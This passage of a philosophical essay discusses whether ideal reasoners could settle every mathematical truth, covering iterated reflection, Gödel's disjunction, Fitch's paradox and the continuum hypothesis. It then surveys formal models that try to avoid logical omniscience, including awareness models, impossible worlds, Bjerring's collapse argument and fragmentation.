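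Martínez therefore does not identify any statement that every possible reasoner would fail to settle, but the argument gives Chalmers more reason to explain why there should be a suitable reasoner for every mathematical truth. For arithmetic, Chalmers suggests that a better reasoner could go beyond us by counting further through the infinite ordinals or by checking all the whole numbers at once.

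### Adding axioms without end

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, calls this kind of incompleteness benign, because whatever justifies us in accepting PA also justifies us in accepting that PA is consistent. We can add that statement as a new axiom. The resulting theory can't prove its own consistency either, so we add another axiom, and then another. After doing this once for every whole number, we can pool the results into a single theory and add its consistency statement too. Logicians number these stages with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The pooled theory is stage ω, and the next is stage ω + 1.

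One can also add something stronger than consistency. A reflection principle for a theory T states that what T proves is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, distinguish two versions:

- Local reflection consists of all statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ".
- Uniform reflection consists of all statements of the form "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

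Consistency is the special case of local reflection in which φ is "0 = 1".

Turing proved in 1939 that stage ω + 1 is enough to prove every truth of the form "every whole number has property F", where a computer can check whether any given number has F. The halting statement has this form, since it is equivalent to "for every n, the machine is still running after n steps". Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection would eventually prove every arithmetical truth. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but he also proved that iterating uniform reflection does prove every true sentence of arithmetic at some stage.

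Chalmers says that repeatedly adding Gödel sentences settles all truths of arithmetic. A Gödel sentence for a theory is constructed to be true exactly when the theory does not prove it. His claim is not quite correct, because Gödel sentences all belong to Turing's class, and adding any number of truths from that class leaves other arithmetical truths unproved. The claim needs Feferman's stronger principle.

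With that correction, the theorems seem to support Chalmers well. Feferman's construction gave an upper bound of ω^(ω^(ω+1)) on the number of stages needed, but Pakhomov and colleagues found much lower bounds. Their bounds depend on how many times a sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". If a true sentence begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks, ω^n + 1 stages are enough, given a suitable way of describing that ordinal. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes differing by 2. It has only two blocks, so if it is true, ω + 1 stages are enough.

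The difficulty is in the phrase "a suitable way of describing". To state that stage ω is consistent, one needs a finite rule that generates its axioms, and many different rules can generate the same axioms. Turing's method for proving the halting statement uses an unusual rule. For each number n, the rule runs the 215-state machine for n steps. If the machine is still running, the rule adds the nth ordinary consistency statement to PA. If the machine has halted, the rule instead adds the statement that the theory generated by this very rule is consistent. (Logicians have a standard technique for writing rules that refer to themselves.) Call the resulting theory T. The proof then takes three steps:

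1. If the machine ever halts, T contains the statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T is then inconsistent.
2. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that T is consistent.
3. Therefore the machine never halts.

The proof is valid. If the machine runs forever, T is just PA with the ordinary consistency statements added, and the axiom in step 2 is true. But someone who doesn't know whether the machine halts has no reason to think that T is this theory, and so no reason to accept the axiom. With an ordinary description of the stages, the theory reached ω + 1 steps from PA would be far too weak to prove that ZFC is consistent.

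Turing saw the problem, remarking that one could prove Fermat's last theorem in this way if it is true, but that its truth "would really be assumed" in accepting a certain number as a notation for an ordinal (quoted in Wrigley 2019, *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*). Feferman's proof uses more elaborate versions of the same device.

A reasoner could try to avoid the problem by moving to a new stage only after an earlier stage has proved that the new stage's notation is genuine. Feferman called such progressions autonomous. A computer could list everything they prove, so by Gödel's theorem they miss some arithmetical truths. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in 1962 that some paths through the notations pass through every ordinal a computer can describe and still miss truths in Turing's class. Other paths reach all arithmetical truths, but according to *On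 the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying one is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths itself.

Wrigley also reports Torkel Franzén's result that a simple computation turns any arithmetical sentence into a number that is a genuine ordinal notation if and only if the sentence is true. A being who could recognise every genuine notation would therefore know every truth of arithmetic, given enough time. This is not evidence that such a being is possible, because anyone who doubts that an ideal reasoner could recognise all the truths will have the same doubt about the notations. We can count as far as ω + 1, so that is not why we have trouble with the halting statement.

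### Checking all the whole numbers

Chalmers's other suggestion, a reasoner who can run through an infinite list, works better. Bertrand Russell thought it merely medically impossible for us to do this. Such a reasoner could settle "every whole number has property F" by checking every number. For a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y", the reasoner would go through all the values of y for each value of x. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" requires another search inside the previous ones, but a sentence of arithmetic contains only finitely many alternations, so the reasoner could settle every such sentence. We can describe this procedure without knowing the answers, and Martínez accepts that an infinite-time machine could know the truths of arithmetic.

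Feferman's theorem depends on the same idea. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that his proof uses reflection to simulate the ω-rule, which permits inferring "φ(x) for every x" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. The carefully chosen notation takes the place of checking every case, which no finite reasoner has done.

This suggestion requires a very strong idealisation. Chalmers sets aside all contingent limits on reasoning, and he has to count the inability to complete infinitely many steps among them. A critic could say that reasoning is by nature finite, so a being who surveyed all the numbers would be doing something else, closer to perception. Chalmers could answer that no particular number of steps marks the point at which a calculation stops being reasoning. That answer works for every finite number of steps, but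 extending it to infinitely many still needs a defence. Wrigley keeps to the usual idealisation in this debate, a mathematician with as much time, paper and brainpower as necessary, but always a finite amount.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that, for such finite but unlimited mathematicians, either the mathematical powers of the human mind exceed those of any machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. These problems would include some about whether particular equations have solutions in whole numbers. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

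Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, states the argument using three sets of sentences. K contains what an idealised human mind could prove, T contains the truths, and F contains the theorems of some formal system, which are also the possible outputs of some Turing machine. The argument assumes that everything in K is true. If K equals F for some formal system, then that system proves only truths, so by the incompleteness theorem there is an arithmetical truth outside F and therefore outside K. So either K differs from F for every formal system, or there are truths that an idealised mind could not prove, or both.

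Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine and can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed a proof in 1961. He argued that, given any consistent machine, he could see that its Gödel sentence was true, although the machine could not prove it. Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the weakness in this kind of argument: one can see that the Gödel sentence is true only if one knows that the machine is consistent, and nothing guarantees that a human being will know that about a complicated machine. Koellner describes a formal framework with axioms for truth, for provability in a system and for provability by the idealised mind. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this framework, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the framework contains no proof that the mind exceeds every machine.

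Some philosophers doubt that the disjunction is well posed. Koellner says he is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Avron (2020) counts three chapters in *Gödel's Disjunction* (2016), edited by Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, that severely criticise the disjunction. They are by Koellner, Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson.

Williamson's chapter considers what any possible creature could know. He argues that for every mathematical truth there could be creatures who know it as an axiom. Their nature would lead them to believe it, and since a mathematical truth could not have been false, they would be in no danger of being wrong. If that is enough for knowledge, no mathematical truth is absolutely undecidable.

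But this makes knowledge very easy to get. Other creatures could be just as convinced of the opposite, and nothing in anyone's reasoning would reveal who was right. The lucky creatures resemble Martínez's machine, which always prints a 1 and so is right whenever the correct answer is 1. Chalmers requires a justification that better reasoning cannot defeat, but learning that equally capable creatures find the opposite axiom just as obvious seems to be a reason to give up one's own. So Williamson's argument supports Chalmers only if a belief can have an undefeatable justification merely by being reliable.

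Wrigley argues instead that some arithmetical truths are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no formal theory humans can recognise as sound settles them. To reach every arithmetical truth by reflection, people would need to recognise the right ordinal notations, and he sees no reason to think they can. He admits that this is not a deductive proof, and he argues that nobody could produce a recognisable example of such a truth. Even if Wrigley is right, Chalmers could be too, because a being able to survey all the whole numbers could still know the truths that idealised humans cannot. Those truths would not be absolutely undecidable in the stricter sense that no possible a priori reasoning could settle them.

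### Fitch's paradox

In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a much shorter argument, which proves that if some truths are in fact unknown, then some truths are unknowable even to ideal reasoners. The argument uses the statement "p, and nobody ever knows p", where p is a truth that nobody ever knows, for example that a certain oak had an even number of leaves on a certain day in 1650.

1. The statement is true, by the choice of p.
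2. Suppose that someone knew it. That person would know both halves and would therefore know p.
3. But whatever anyone knows is true. So the second half would be true, and nobody would ever know p.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody could know the statement.

If every truth were knowable, then, there could be no unknown truths at all, and someone would have to know about the leaves.

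This does not threaten the view that every mathematical truth is knowable. Suppose that nobody ever factors RSA-2048 and that its smaller prime factor ends in 7. Then nobody can know the statement "the smaller prime factor ends in 7, and nobody ever knows this". The second half of that statement is about what people know, so the statement as a whole is not mathematical. The first half is mathematical, and anyone could come to know it by doing the division.

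The paradox also does not refute Chalmers's thesis that PQTI, his basic description of the world, settles every truth. The thesis requires only that the conditional "if PQTI, then S" is a priori for every truth S, not that S itself is knowable. In the oak example, a reasoner can infer from PQTI that the number of leaves was even and that nobody ever knows this. But the reasoner only supposes that PQTI is true, so they learn a conditional, not the statement that Fitch proved unknowable.

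### Three views of the continuum hypothesis

A reasoner who could survey all the whole numbers might still be unable to settle the continuum hypothesis, which is about sets of real numbers. Unlike the halting statement, it could be independent of ZFC and still be false. Aaronson (2020) points out in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* that ZFC with the hypothesis and ZFC with its negation are both at least somewhat plausible descriptions of the sets, and both have defenders.

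On one view, the continuum hypothesis has no determinate truth value. In the late 1930s, Gödel took a similar position on the axiom that all sets are constructible, meaning that one can build them in stages from sets definable at earlier stages. He thought this axiom, which implies the continuum hypothesis, was very probably absolutely undecidable and that set theory would divide into two systems, as geometry had into Euclidean and non-Euclidean. Chalmers's account can accommodate the view that the continuum hypothesis is indeterminate. He counts a hypothesis as ideally conceivable only if ideal reasoning cannot rule out that it is determinately true. If it is a priori that the continuum hypothesis is indeterminate, then neither it nor its negation is ideally conceivable, so neither is a counterexample to his principle.

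The usual argument for indeterminacy is that the continuum hypothesis is undecidable in some absolute way in which ordinary axioms are not. This argument needs a sense of "absolutely undecidable" that applies to the continuum hypothesis but not to typical axioms, and that makes whatever it applies to indeterminate. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *What is Absolute Undecidability?* (2012) that one could not hope to establish all three on any understanding of the term. For instance, if absolute undecidability means only that ZFC doesn't settle a statement, it doesn't show that the statement is indeterminate, since the halting statement is also independent of ZFC.

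The second view is that new axioms could settle the question, and there is an encouraging precedent. In 1925 the mathematician Nikolai Luzin declared that nobody would ever know whether the projective sets, a class of relatively simple sets of real numbers, are all measurable. Roughly, a set is measurable if it has a well-defined length. ZFC does not settle Luzin's question, but axioms asserting the existence of very large infinite sets do. Koellner argues that a network of theorems makes a compelling case for such axioms, which by his account have settled most of the statements once proposed as absolutely undecidable.

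Large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. The set theorist Hugh Woodin built a case against it on principles that go beyond those axioms, and *The Continuum Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents a parallel case for it. Supporters of a new axiom often argue for it by its consequences, much as physicists argue for a law of nature, but it is unclear whether evidence of this kind could satisfy an ideal reasoner. Ash and Clarke-Doane reply in *Intuition and Observation* that physicists largely agree about their observations, while mathematicians disagree about the intuitions that an axiom has to fit. If two ideal reasoners could start from different intuitions and each arrive at a coherent system, neither would have an undefeatable justification for preferring one system to the other.

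According to the third view, the continuum hypothesis is true or false but no a priori reasoning could show which. It would then be absolutely undecidable, and a counterexample to the stronger of Chalmers's two principles, though not necessarily to the weaker. This view is very hard to establish. As Koellner observes, one can show that a statement is not absolutely undecidable by finding and justifying axioms that settle it. To show that it is absolutely undecidable, one would need a notion of justification that is certain to include every possible justification, and a proof that the statement remains open even then. A formal definition of "justified proof" would not be enough, because Gödel's construction produces a further statement that the definition leaves out but that a reasoner could still be justified in accepting. Koellner finds no good argument at present that any particular sentence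 is absolutely undecidable.

### Verdicts on the two statements

An ideal reasoner could very probably settle the halting statement. If the 215-state machine halts, a finite run shows it. If it never halts, a reasoner who can complete infinitely many steps could learn this by following the whole run. A reasoner limited to finitely many steps would need another justification. The best one available is whatever supports the axioms of ZFC, since good reasons for accepting ZFC are also good reasons for believing it consistent. Frege's axioms once seemed well supported too, so human mathematicians can't be sure that their reasons will survive better reasoning. But if those reasons survive, the halting statement is a priori even by a standard that allows only finite reasoning. The statement is absolutely undecidable only if no reasoner could complete an infinite survey and nobody could have an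 undefeatable a priori justification for axioms that prove it.

There is no comparable argument about the continuum hypothesis. A being who could inspect every set of real numbers could check whether any of them has an intermediate size. But saying that this being would get a definite answer assumes that there is a definite collection of all these sets, which people who think the hypothesis is indeterminate deny. Nobody has described a procedure that would settle the question without this assumption, and nobody has ruled out that a further axiom could settle it. It is therefore unknown whether the continuum hypothesis is a priori, and whether it is a counterexample to the principle that ideal negative conceivability entails possibility.

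## How models of knowledge produce logical omniscience, and attempts to remove it

Philosophers who ask what an ideal reasoner could know choose that standard deliberately. People who build formal models of knowledge often end up with a similar standard without wanting it, because it follows from how the models define knowledge.

Most of these models go back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka started from the idea that learning rules out possibilities that ignorance leaves open. On his definition, an agent knows that p if and only if p is true in every possible world compatible with what she knows. Suppose Alice has seen from her window that it is raining but has not checked the letterbox. It is raining in every world compatible with what she knows, but she has a letter in only some of them. She therefore knows that it is raining but not whether she has a letter.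 The definition would be circular as an explanation of what knowledge is, but it can be used to build a model. The modeller lists some worlds, decides which simple sentences are true in each, and marks the worlds that Alice considers possible.

Logical omniscience follows in three steps:

1. Suppose Alice knows p, and q is a logical consequence of p. By the definition, p is true in every world she considers possible.
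2. No possible world violates logic, so q is also true in every one of these worlds.
3. By the definition again, Alice knows q.

The same argument works for any number of premises, including none. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so Alice knows all of them. The length of the proof from p to q makes no difference.

Suppose the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in 7. If Alice knows the usual axioms of arithmetic, she also knows this, because it follows from them. If the modeller uses only worlds that could really have existed, there is no need to assume that she knows the axioms, because every mathematical truth holds in all such worlds and Alice therefore knows all of mathematics. She knows the halting statement if it is true, although ZFC does not prove it, and she knows whether the continuum hypothesis is true if it has a truth value. An ideal reasoner might not know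 all of this.

Logical omniscience is harmless for some purposes, but Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention several where it is not. One is computer security, where the adversary is assumed to be unable to factor large numbers. An RSA public key and an encrypted message determine the original message. In Hintikka's models, an eavesdropper who has both therefore knows the original message, so every code of this kind counts as broken.

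### Which possibilities to include

One way to change the result is to replace possible worlds with scenarios, which Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, describes as maximally specific ways things might be. The set of all scenarios is epistemic space. A hypothesis is strictly epistemically possible for Alice if it is true in some scenario that her knowledge leaves open. It is deeply epistemically possible if it is true in at least one scenario, even one her knowledge rules out, so the deeply possible hypotheses are those that would remain open for someone who knew nothing.

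"Water is not H2O" is true in some scenarios, although on Kripke's view it is true in no possible world. Chalmers mainly works with an idealised version of epistemic space, in which a hypothesis is deeply possible unless a priori reasoning, however long, can rule it out. This version expresses the ideal conceivability of his earlier work as a space of worlds. An agent modelled this way need not know what water is made of but is still omniscient about arithmetic, because a false statement about a number's factors is true in no scenario.

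In such a space, an a priori truth excludes no scenarios, so learning one provides no information. Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, objects that deductions obviously can inform people. In June 1902 Russell wrote to Frege that a contradiction followed from his axioms, and it would be strange to say that Frege learned nothing from the letter. Chalmers accepts that his idealised space suits idealised reasoners best, and he describes a maximally liberal alternative in which every set of sentences is a scenario, including sets that contain "0 = 1". This space can represent any ignorance, but it has almost no structure. Even two sentences with the same meaning would be true in different scenarios, because they are different sentences.

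Robert Stalnaker explains Alice's ignorance using only ordinary possible worlds. On his view, what a person believes is a set of possible worlds. "2 + 2 = 4" and "the smaller prime ends in 7" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition, which Alice already knows. She does not know that the second sentence expresses it, because she has not excluded possible worlds in which people use those words with other meanings and the sentence is false. Her ignorance is then about language, and it is the same ordinary kind of ignorance as not knowing whether she has a letter.

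This defence has a serious drawback. It implies that a mathematician who proves a theorem learns something about sentences, but a code-breaker who factors RSA-2048 seems to learn something about a number. Closure also remains a problem. Alice knows what the words in the factor statement mean, and given those meanings, the truth of the sentence follows by arithmetic. If she knows every consequence of what she knows, she should know that the sentence is true. Stalnaker therefore also needs the idea that a person's knowledge is divided into parts that she may not have combined. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, thinks the combined strategy has serious problems.

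Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, accept the linguistic explanation for some cases. Someone who knows that roses are red may hesitate over the same sentence with a thousand "nots" in front of it, plausibly only because the person has lost track of the grammar. But they do not find it plausible that Goldbach's conjecture, if true, expresses something that everyone easily knows.

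### Four repairs

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to build a model in which Alice can fail to know a consequence of what she knows. In each model, we can call a hypothesis conceivable for Alice if she does not know that it is false. This is a formal counterpart of prima facie conceivability.

The simplest repair is to give Alice a list of sentences for each world and stipulate that she knows a sentence there if and only if it is on the list. No sentence has to be on the list, even if it follows from others that are. Alice can therefore know "it is raining and cold" without knowing "it is raining", and "0 = 1" is conceivable for her unless its negation is on the list. A bare list only records what Alice knows, so the modeller has to find that out by other means. The computer scientist Kurt Konolige made the list less arbitrary by generating it from a few initial sentences with an incomplete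 set of inference rules.

In an awareness model, Alice knows a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible and is also on a separate list of sentences she is aware of. This suits cases where someone lacks a concept. Hawke and colleagues borrow Stalnaker's example of William III, who reigned in England in the 1690s. William might have known that England could avoid war with France, but he could not have known that England could avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no thoughts about nuclear weapons. The modeller can represent this by leaving every sentence that mentions nuclear weapons off his list.

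An awareness model fits the factor statement less well. Alice understands the sentence, so "aware" would have to mean something like "able to compute". The model also still contains no world in which the smaller prime ends in 3. That hypothesis is conceivable for Alice only because "it does not end in 3" is missing from her awareness list. Halpern and Pucella make the same point about someone who cannot tell whether a large number is prime. An awareness model describes the agent from the point of view of a modeller who knows the answer, and leaves out the alternatives as the agent sees them.

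The third repair replaces the list with an algorithm. Given a sentence, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and Alice knows the sentence if the result is "Yes". Computer security researchers often use an adversary that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This adversary can separate joined messages, decrypt a message if he has the key, and build new messages from old ones, but he cannot break a code. To determine whether he has a given message, the algorithm tries to derive it by these rules from his keys and the messages he has intercepted. If Alice's algorithm tries every divisor up to a million and then stops, it returns "?" for the factor statement, and both the statement and its negation are conceivable for her.

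This works well when the modeller knows which algorithm the agent uses. But suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, and doesn't know how Eve would do it. Halpern and Pucella suggest that an awareness model is more convenient in this case. Eve is aware of the message's content in some of the worlds Alice considers possible and unaware of it in others, and Alice can consider how likely each case is without knowing Eve's method.

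The last repair adds impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic or mathematics can fail. An impossible world can be any set of sentences, and the sentences in the set are the ones true in that world. Alice knows a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible, including the impossible ones. For the factor statement, four worlds are enough, one for each of the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Three of them are impossible, but Alice cannot tell which. In this model, "the smaller prime ends in 3" is conceivable in a fuller sense than in an awareness model, because it is true in one of the worlds.

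It is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella propose starting from a rough description and removing only the worlds that a simple test can reject. If Alice wonders which of k numbers are prime, there are 2^k combinations of answers, and all but one are impossible. A simple test might remove every world in which 3 is not prime, but it could not settle whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is prime. If Alice later computes one of the answers, she drops the worlds that disagree with it. The description doesn't specify how multiplication works in these worlds, so the contradictions don't appear in it.

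By one measure, the four repairs are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences, however absurd, and any consistent set of facts about the world, each repair yields a model in which the facts hold and Alice knows exactly the sentences on the list. For awareness models, however, the proof relies on the trick of having Alice consider no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so the awareness list alone determines what she knows.

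The equivalence fails if Alice must consider at least one genuinely possible world. In awareness models and impossible-worlds models, she then cannot know two sentences that contradict each other, since they are not both true in that world. But a list can still contain both, and a faulty algorithm can still answer "Yes" to both. Under the same condition, if Alice knows that she knows something in an impossible-worlds model, she knows it. This does not always hold in an awareness model, because her awareness can differ between the actual world and the worlds she considers possible.

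The two approaches differ more when probabilities are added. An awareness list limits what Alice knows but doesn't affect her probabilities, so "the smaller prime ends in 3" has probability 0 for her, as it would for a logically omniscient agent in ordinary probability theory. With impossible worlds, she can give each of the four possible last digits a probability of 1/4. But unless the modeller restricts the impossible worlds, the only requirement is that each probability lies between 0 and 1, so Alice could give both a sentence and its negation a probability of 0.9.

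### The logically competent agent

The repairs make ignorance possible, but they permit too much of it. Without further restrictions, they can all describe someone who knows that it is raining and cold but not that it is raining. Most people are neither like this nor logically omniscient. It is harder to model a logically competent agent, who misses difficult consequences but not obvious ones. Chalmers has called a closely related task perhaps the biggest open problem in the study of non-ideal epistemic space.

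Bjerring quotes a letter in which the philosopher David Lewis described the problem to Graham Priest, a logician who works on inconsistent theories. Lewis said that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand how to tell the subtle impossibilities from the blatant ones.

Bjerring measures how obvious an inconsistency is by counting the inference steps needed to reach a contradiction. Sentence length is a poor guide, because Goldbach's conjecture is short but neither it nor its negation is obviously false, while a very long contradiction can still be obvious. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a basic rule produces a sentence and its negation, and subtly inconsistent if it takes more. For example, "A", "if A then B" and "not B" are blatantly inconsistent, because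 one inference gives B. "A", "B", "if A, then if B then C" and "not C" are subtly inconsistent, because it takes two inferences to reach C.

Jago had already used steps in this way to rank impossible worlds. The lowest are worlds in which something like "0 = 1" or "this square is round" is true. The more inferences it takes to derive such an absurdity from what is true in an impossible world, the higher that world ranks. An agent who can be expected to reject one world can also be expected to reject every world ranked below it.

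Jago thinks it is vague what we can expect a rational agent to notice, just as it is vague how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. He therefore does not fix a number of steps beyond which a world counts as a genuine possibility for such an agent. Some worlds are borderline cases, and on the account he prefers, a world can belong to epistemic space to a degree between 0 and 1. Russell's letter was informative because it allowed Frege to exclude worlds whose impossibility was not obvious.

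### Why complete impossible worlds collapse

Jago's proposal requires impossible worlds whose contradictions take many steps to derive. Bjerring argues in *Problems in Epistemic Space* that no such worlds exist if worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true in each world.

A chain of conditionals shows why. Suppose that in some complete world P1 is true, P1000 is false, and all 999 conditionals "if P1 then P2", "if P2 then P3" and so on up to "if P999 then P1000" are true. Deriving P1000 from P1 takes 999 inferences, but a single inference is enough to expose a contradiction in this world. Since the first sentence in the series is true and the last is false, somewhere a true sentence comes immediately before a false one. If P412 is true and P413 is false, for instance, then "P412", "if P412 then P413" and "not P413" are all true in this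 world. P413 follows from the first two in one inference and contradicts the third.

The general proof does the same with any derivation:

1. Take a complete impossible world w. If some sentence and its negation are both true in w, then w is already blatantly impossible. Suppose there is no such pair.
2. Everything follows from an inconsistent set of sentences. So there is a derivation that starts from sentences true in w and ends with a sentence that is not true in w.
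3. Read the derivation from the top and stop at the first line that is not true in w. This line is not one of the starting sentences, since they are all true in w. It is therefore either a basic axiom of logic or the result of applying one rule to earlier lines, all of which are true in w.
4. Since w is complete, the negation of this line is true in w. So one step of reasoning from truths in w contradicts another truth in w, and w is blatantly impossible.

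It follows that a model cannot have impossible worlds if all its worlds are complete and none is blatantly impossible. A logically competent agent rules out every blatantly impossible world. If all worlds are complete, this leaves only possible worlds, so by Hintikka's definition she is logically omniscient.

For example, consider a complete world in which the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3. If the world specifies which number this factor is, then some small step in the long division is wrong in that world. If it does not, then it is true in that world that some number on a finite list is the factor, but also that each number on the list is not. Ruling out the numbers one at a time will lead to a contradiction at some point.

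For complete worlds, the theorem answers Jago's appeal to vagueness. Every impossible complete world is at most one step from a contradiction, so no long series of worlds exists in which the boundary could be vague. But the theorem shows only that each of these worlds contains an obvious mistake, which Alice might never find. She could check the crucial step in a moment if someone pointed it out, but finding it could take as long as factoring the number. This fits well with Halpern and Pucella's suggestion that people often fail to recognise an impossible world because they do not look at it carefully.

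A modeller could therefore keep the worlds whose mistakes concern sentences that Alice does not consider. But if she never misses an obvious inference among the sentences she does consider, then by the same argument she knows the result of every derivation that uses only those sentences, however long. The modeller also has to explain which sentences Alice considers, and the worlds do not determine this.

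Another option is to use partial worlds, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. This seems realistic, since people rarely imagine anything close to a complete world, and Bjerring's theorem does not rule it out. But Bjerring argues in *Problems in Epistemic Space* that partial worlds lead to a dilemma. Suppose "it is raining and cold" is true in a world and everything else is undetermined. No contradiction follows, but a competent agent should reject this world as a description of how things might be, because whether it is raining is undetermined there. If Alice does not reject such worlds, she does not know even the simplest logical truths, since they are undetermined there too.

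Suppose, then, that Alice rejects every partial world that leaves out something that follows in one step from what is true in it. If a world leaves out a more distant consequence, the derivation of that consequence has a first line that is not true in the world. That line follows in one step from truths in the world, so Alice rejects the world. She therefore rejects every world that leaves out any consequence, and is omniscient again. Bjerring concludes that modellers of ordinary agents should give up the principle that every gain in information eliminates some worlds.

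A defender of Jago could reply that the vagueness concerns which omissions matter. If Alice knows the axioms but not a distant theorem, her knowledge must end somewhere along the proof, but it may be indeterminate where, just as no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. This is a reasonable description of ordinary ignorance, but the defender must still accept that Alice misses some obvious inference, even if nobody can say which. Hawke and colleagues view Jago's later work more favourably and say it successfully models agents between total incapacity and omniscience. But they admit that those two limits are far apart, and Bjerring's standard of never missing an obvious inference is much stricter.

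### Adding time to the model

Logical omniscience can also arise without appeal to worlds. Suppose that Alice always knows whatever follows in one step from what she knows. If she knows the premises of a proof, then she knows its first inferred line, so she also knows the next line, and so on to the end. Taken literally, this principle of competence implies omniscience. Bjerring avoids this by separating the sentences Alice starts with at a given time from those she can infer from them in one step. A model that makes this distinction has to represent reasoning as taking time.

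Some later models represent the steps by which an agent draws conclusions. Johan van Benthem distinguishes implicit knowledge, which is closed under logical consequence, from explicit knowledge, which is what the agent has realised. If Alice explicitly knows "A" and "if A then B", she may not explicitly know B until she realises it. Bjerring and Mattias Skipper replace the claim that a competent agent believes all the obvious consequences of her beliefs with the claim that she can come to believe, by n steps of reasoning, whatever follows from them in n steps. In the model of Anthia Solaki and her colleagues, each inference uses up cognitive resources, so an agent can run out before reaching a conclusion.

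These models avoid the collapse because Alice's ability to take any single step does not imply that she has taken them all. If someone handed her the smaller prime, she could confirm the last digit by doing the division. Until she has done it, she does not know the answer, but not because she lacks competence. What is conceivable for her therefore changes as she works. But calling a conclusion reachable in n steps is not very informative if n is more steps than anyone could take, as it is when Alice has to search for the prime by trial division.

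Hawke and colleagues raise two further objections to explaining knowledge by inference. The first is that some knowledge requires no inference. Anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late already knows that he is late, however poorly they reason, because the second fact is part of the first. A model that treats this as an inference someone might fail to make underestimates what that person knows.

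Second, correct inference can make someone lose knowledge. In one of their examples, Beth knows a theorem because her reliable tutor told her. She also believes a second theorem because her professor told her, but the professor, who is rarely wrong, is wrong this time. Beth then proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. She sensibly concludes that her tutor may have been wrong and stops believing the first theorem, so she no longer knows it. Before she finished the proof, things she knew implied that the professor's theorem was false, but her reasoning did not lead her to know this. A model in which every correct step adds to an agent's knowledge gets this case wrong.

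### Separate frames of mind and separate topics

People sometimes know all the premises of an easy inference but fail to put them together. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and he also knows that Boston is the more northerly city. It may still not occur to him that a trip to see Fred would take Mary north. On the fragmentation view, which Lewis and Stalnaker both defended, Jones has several frames of mind, each containing part of his knowledge. He knows something if he knows it in at least one frame, but he may not know what follows from combining the contents of different frames.

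Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have built a decision theory on this idea. It represents one person by several sets of probabilities, each guiding a different kind of choice. For example, someone might immediately confirm that a number on a slip of paper is a factor of another, but be unable to name that factor when asked. In the theory, more batches of obvious logical information become available as the person's attention shifts. Its agents are logically competent but not omniscient, and thinking is partly a matter of bringing separate pieces of information together.

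Fragmentation alone cannot remove logical omniscience. If each frame of mind is an ordinary set of possible worlds, every mathematical truth holds in all of those worlds, so Jones knows all of mathematics in every frame of mind. Elga and Rayo avoid this by requiring only obvious logical information to be available at any one time, so their theory also depends on an account of what is obvious.

Hawke and colleagues think that much of this debate addresses a secondary problem. For them, the fundamental problem is to determine what else someone who knows certain things must know, simply because of what knowledge is. The answer should hold for every agent, regardless of how much she can compute or how she ought to reason. It should imply that knowing one thing sometimes guarantees knowing another, as with Jones's lateness, but does not guarantee knowing every consequence.

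They give three reasons why knowledge is not closed under consequence: an agent's mind can be fragmented, new knowledge can undermine old knowledge (as it did for Beth), and what a sentence expresses has a topic as well as truth conditions. In their model, an agent knows a sentence in a given frame of mind if the sentence is true in every world that the frame leaves open and its topic is part of the frame's topic. William III could know that France would not go to war without knowing that France would not go to nuclear war, because only the second fact concerns nuclear weapons. Similarly, an agent can know A without knowing "A or B", because B may introduce a new topic. But anyone who knows "A and B" knows A.

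This works well for people who lack a concept, but it fails for the factor statement. "The smaller prime ends in 7" has the same topic as "the smaller prime either ends in 7 or does not". Both are true in every possible world, so in the model anyone who knows the second sentence, which is trivial, also knows the first. Hawke and colleagues raise the same problem using Goldbach's conjecture and agree that the result is implausible. One remedy they consider is to admit worlds that are mathematically but not logically impossible.

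That remedy does not solve a second problem. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and Alice knows the conjunction of those axioms with "Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false". The model implies that she knows the conjecture. Adding worlds would prevent this only if some of them made the axioms true and a logical consequence of them false, and Hawke and colleagues fear that this would lead back to counting every set of sentences as a world. They suggest redefining knowledge of a conjunction instead, so that Alice can know one part in one frame of mind and the other part in another. She would then know the conjecture only if she had drawn the necessary inferences.

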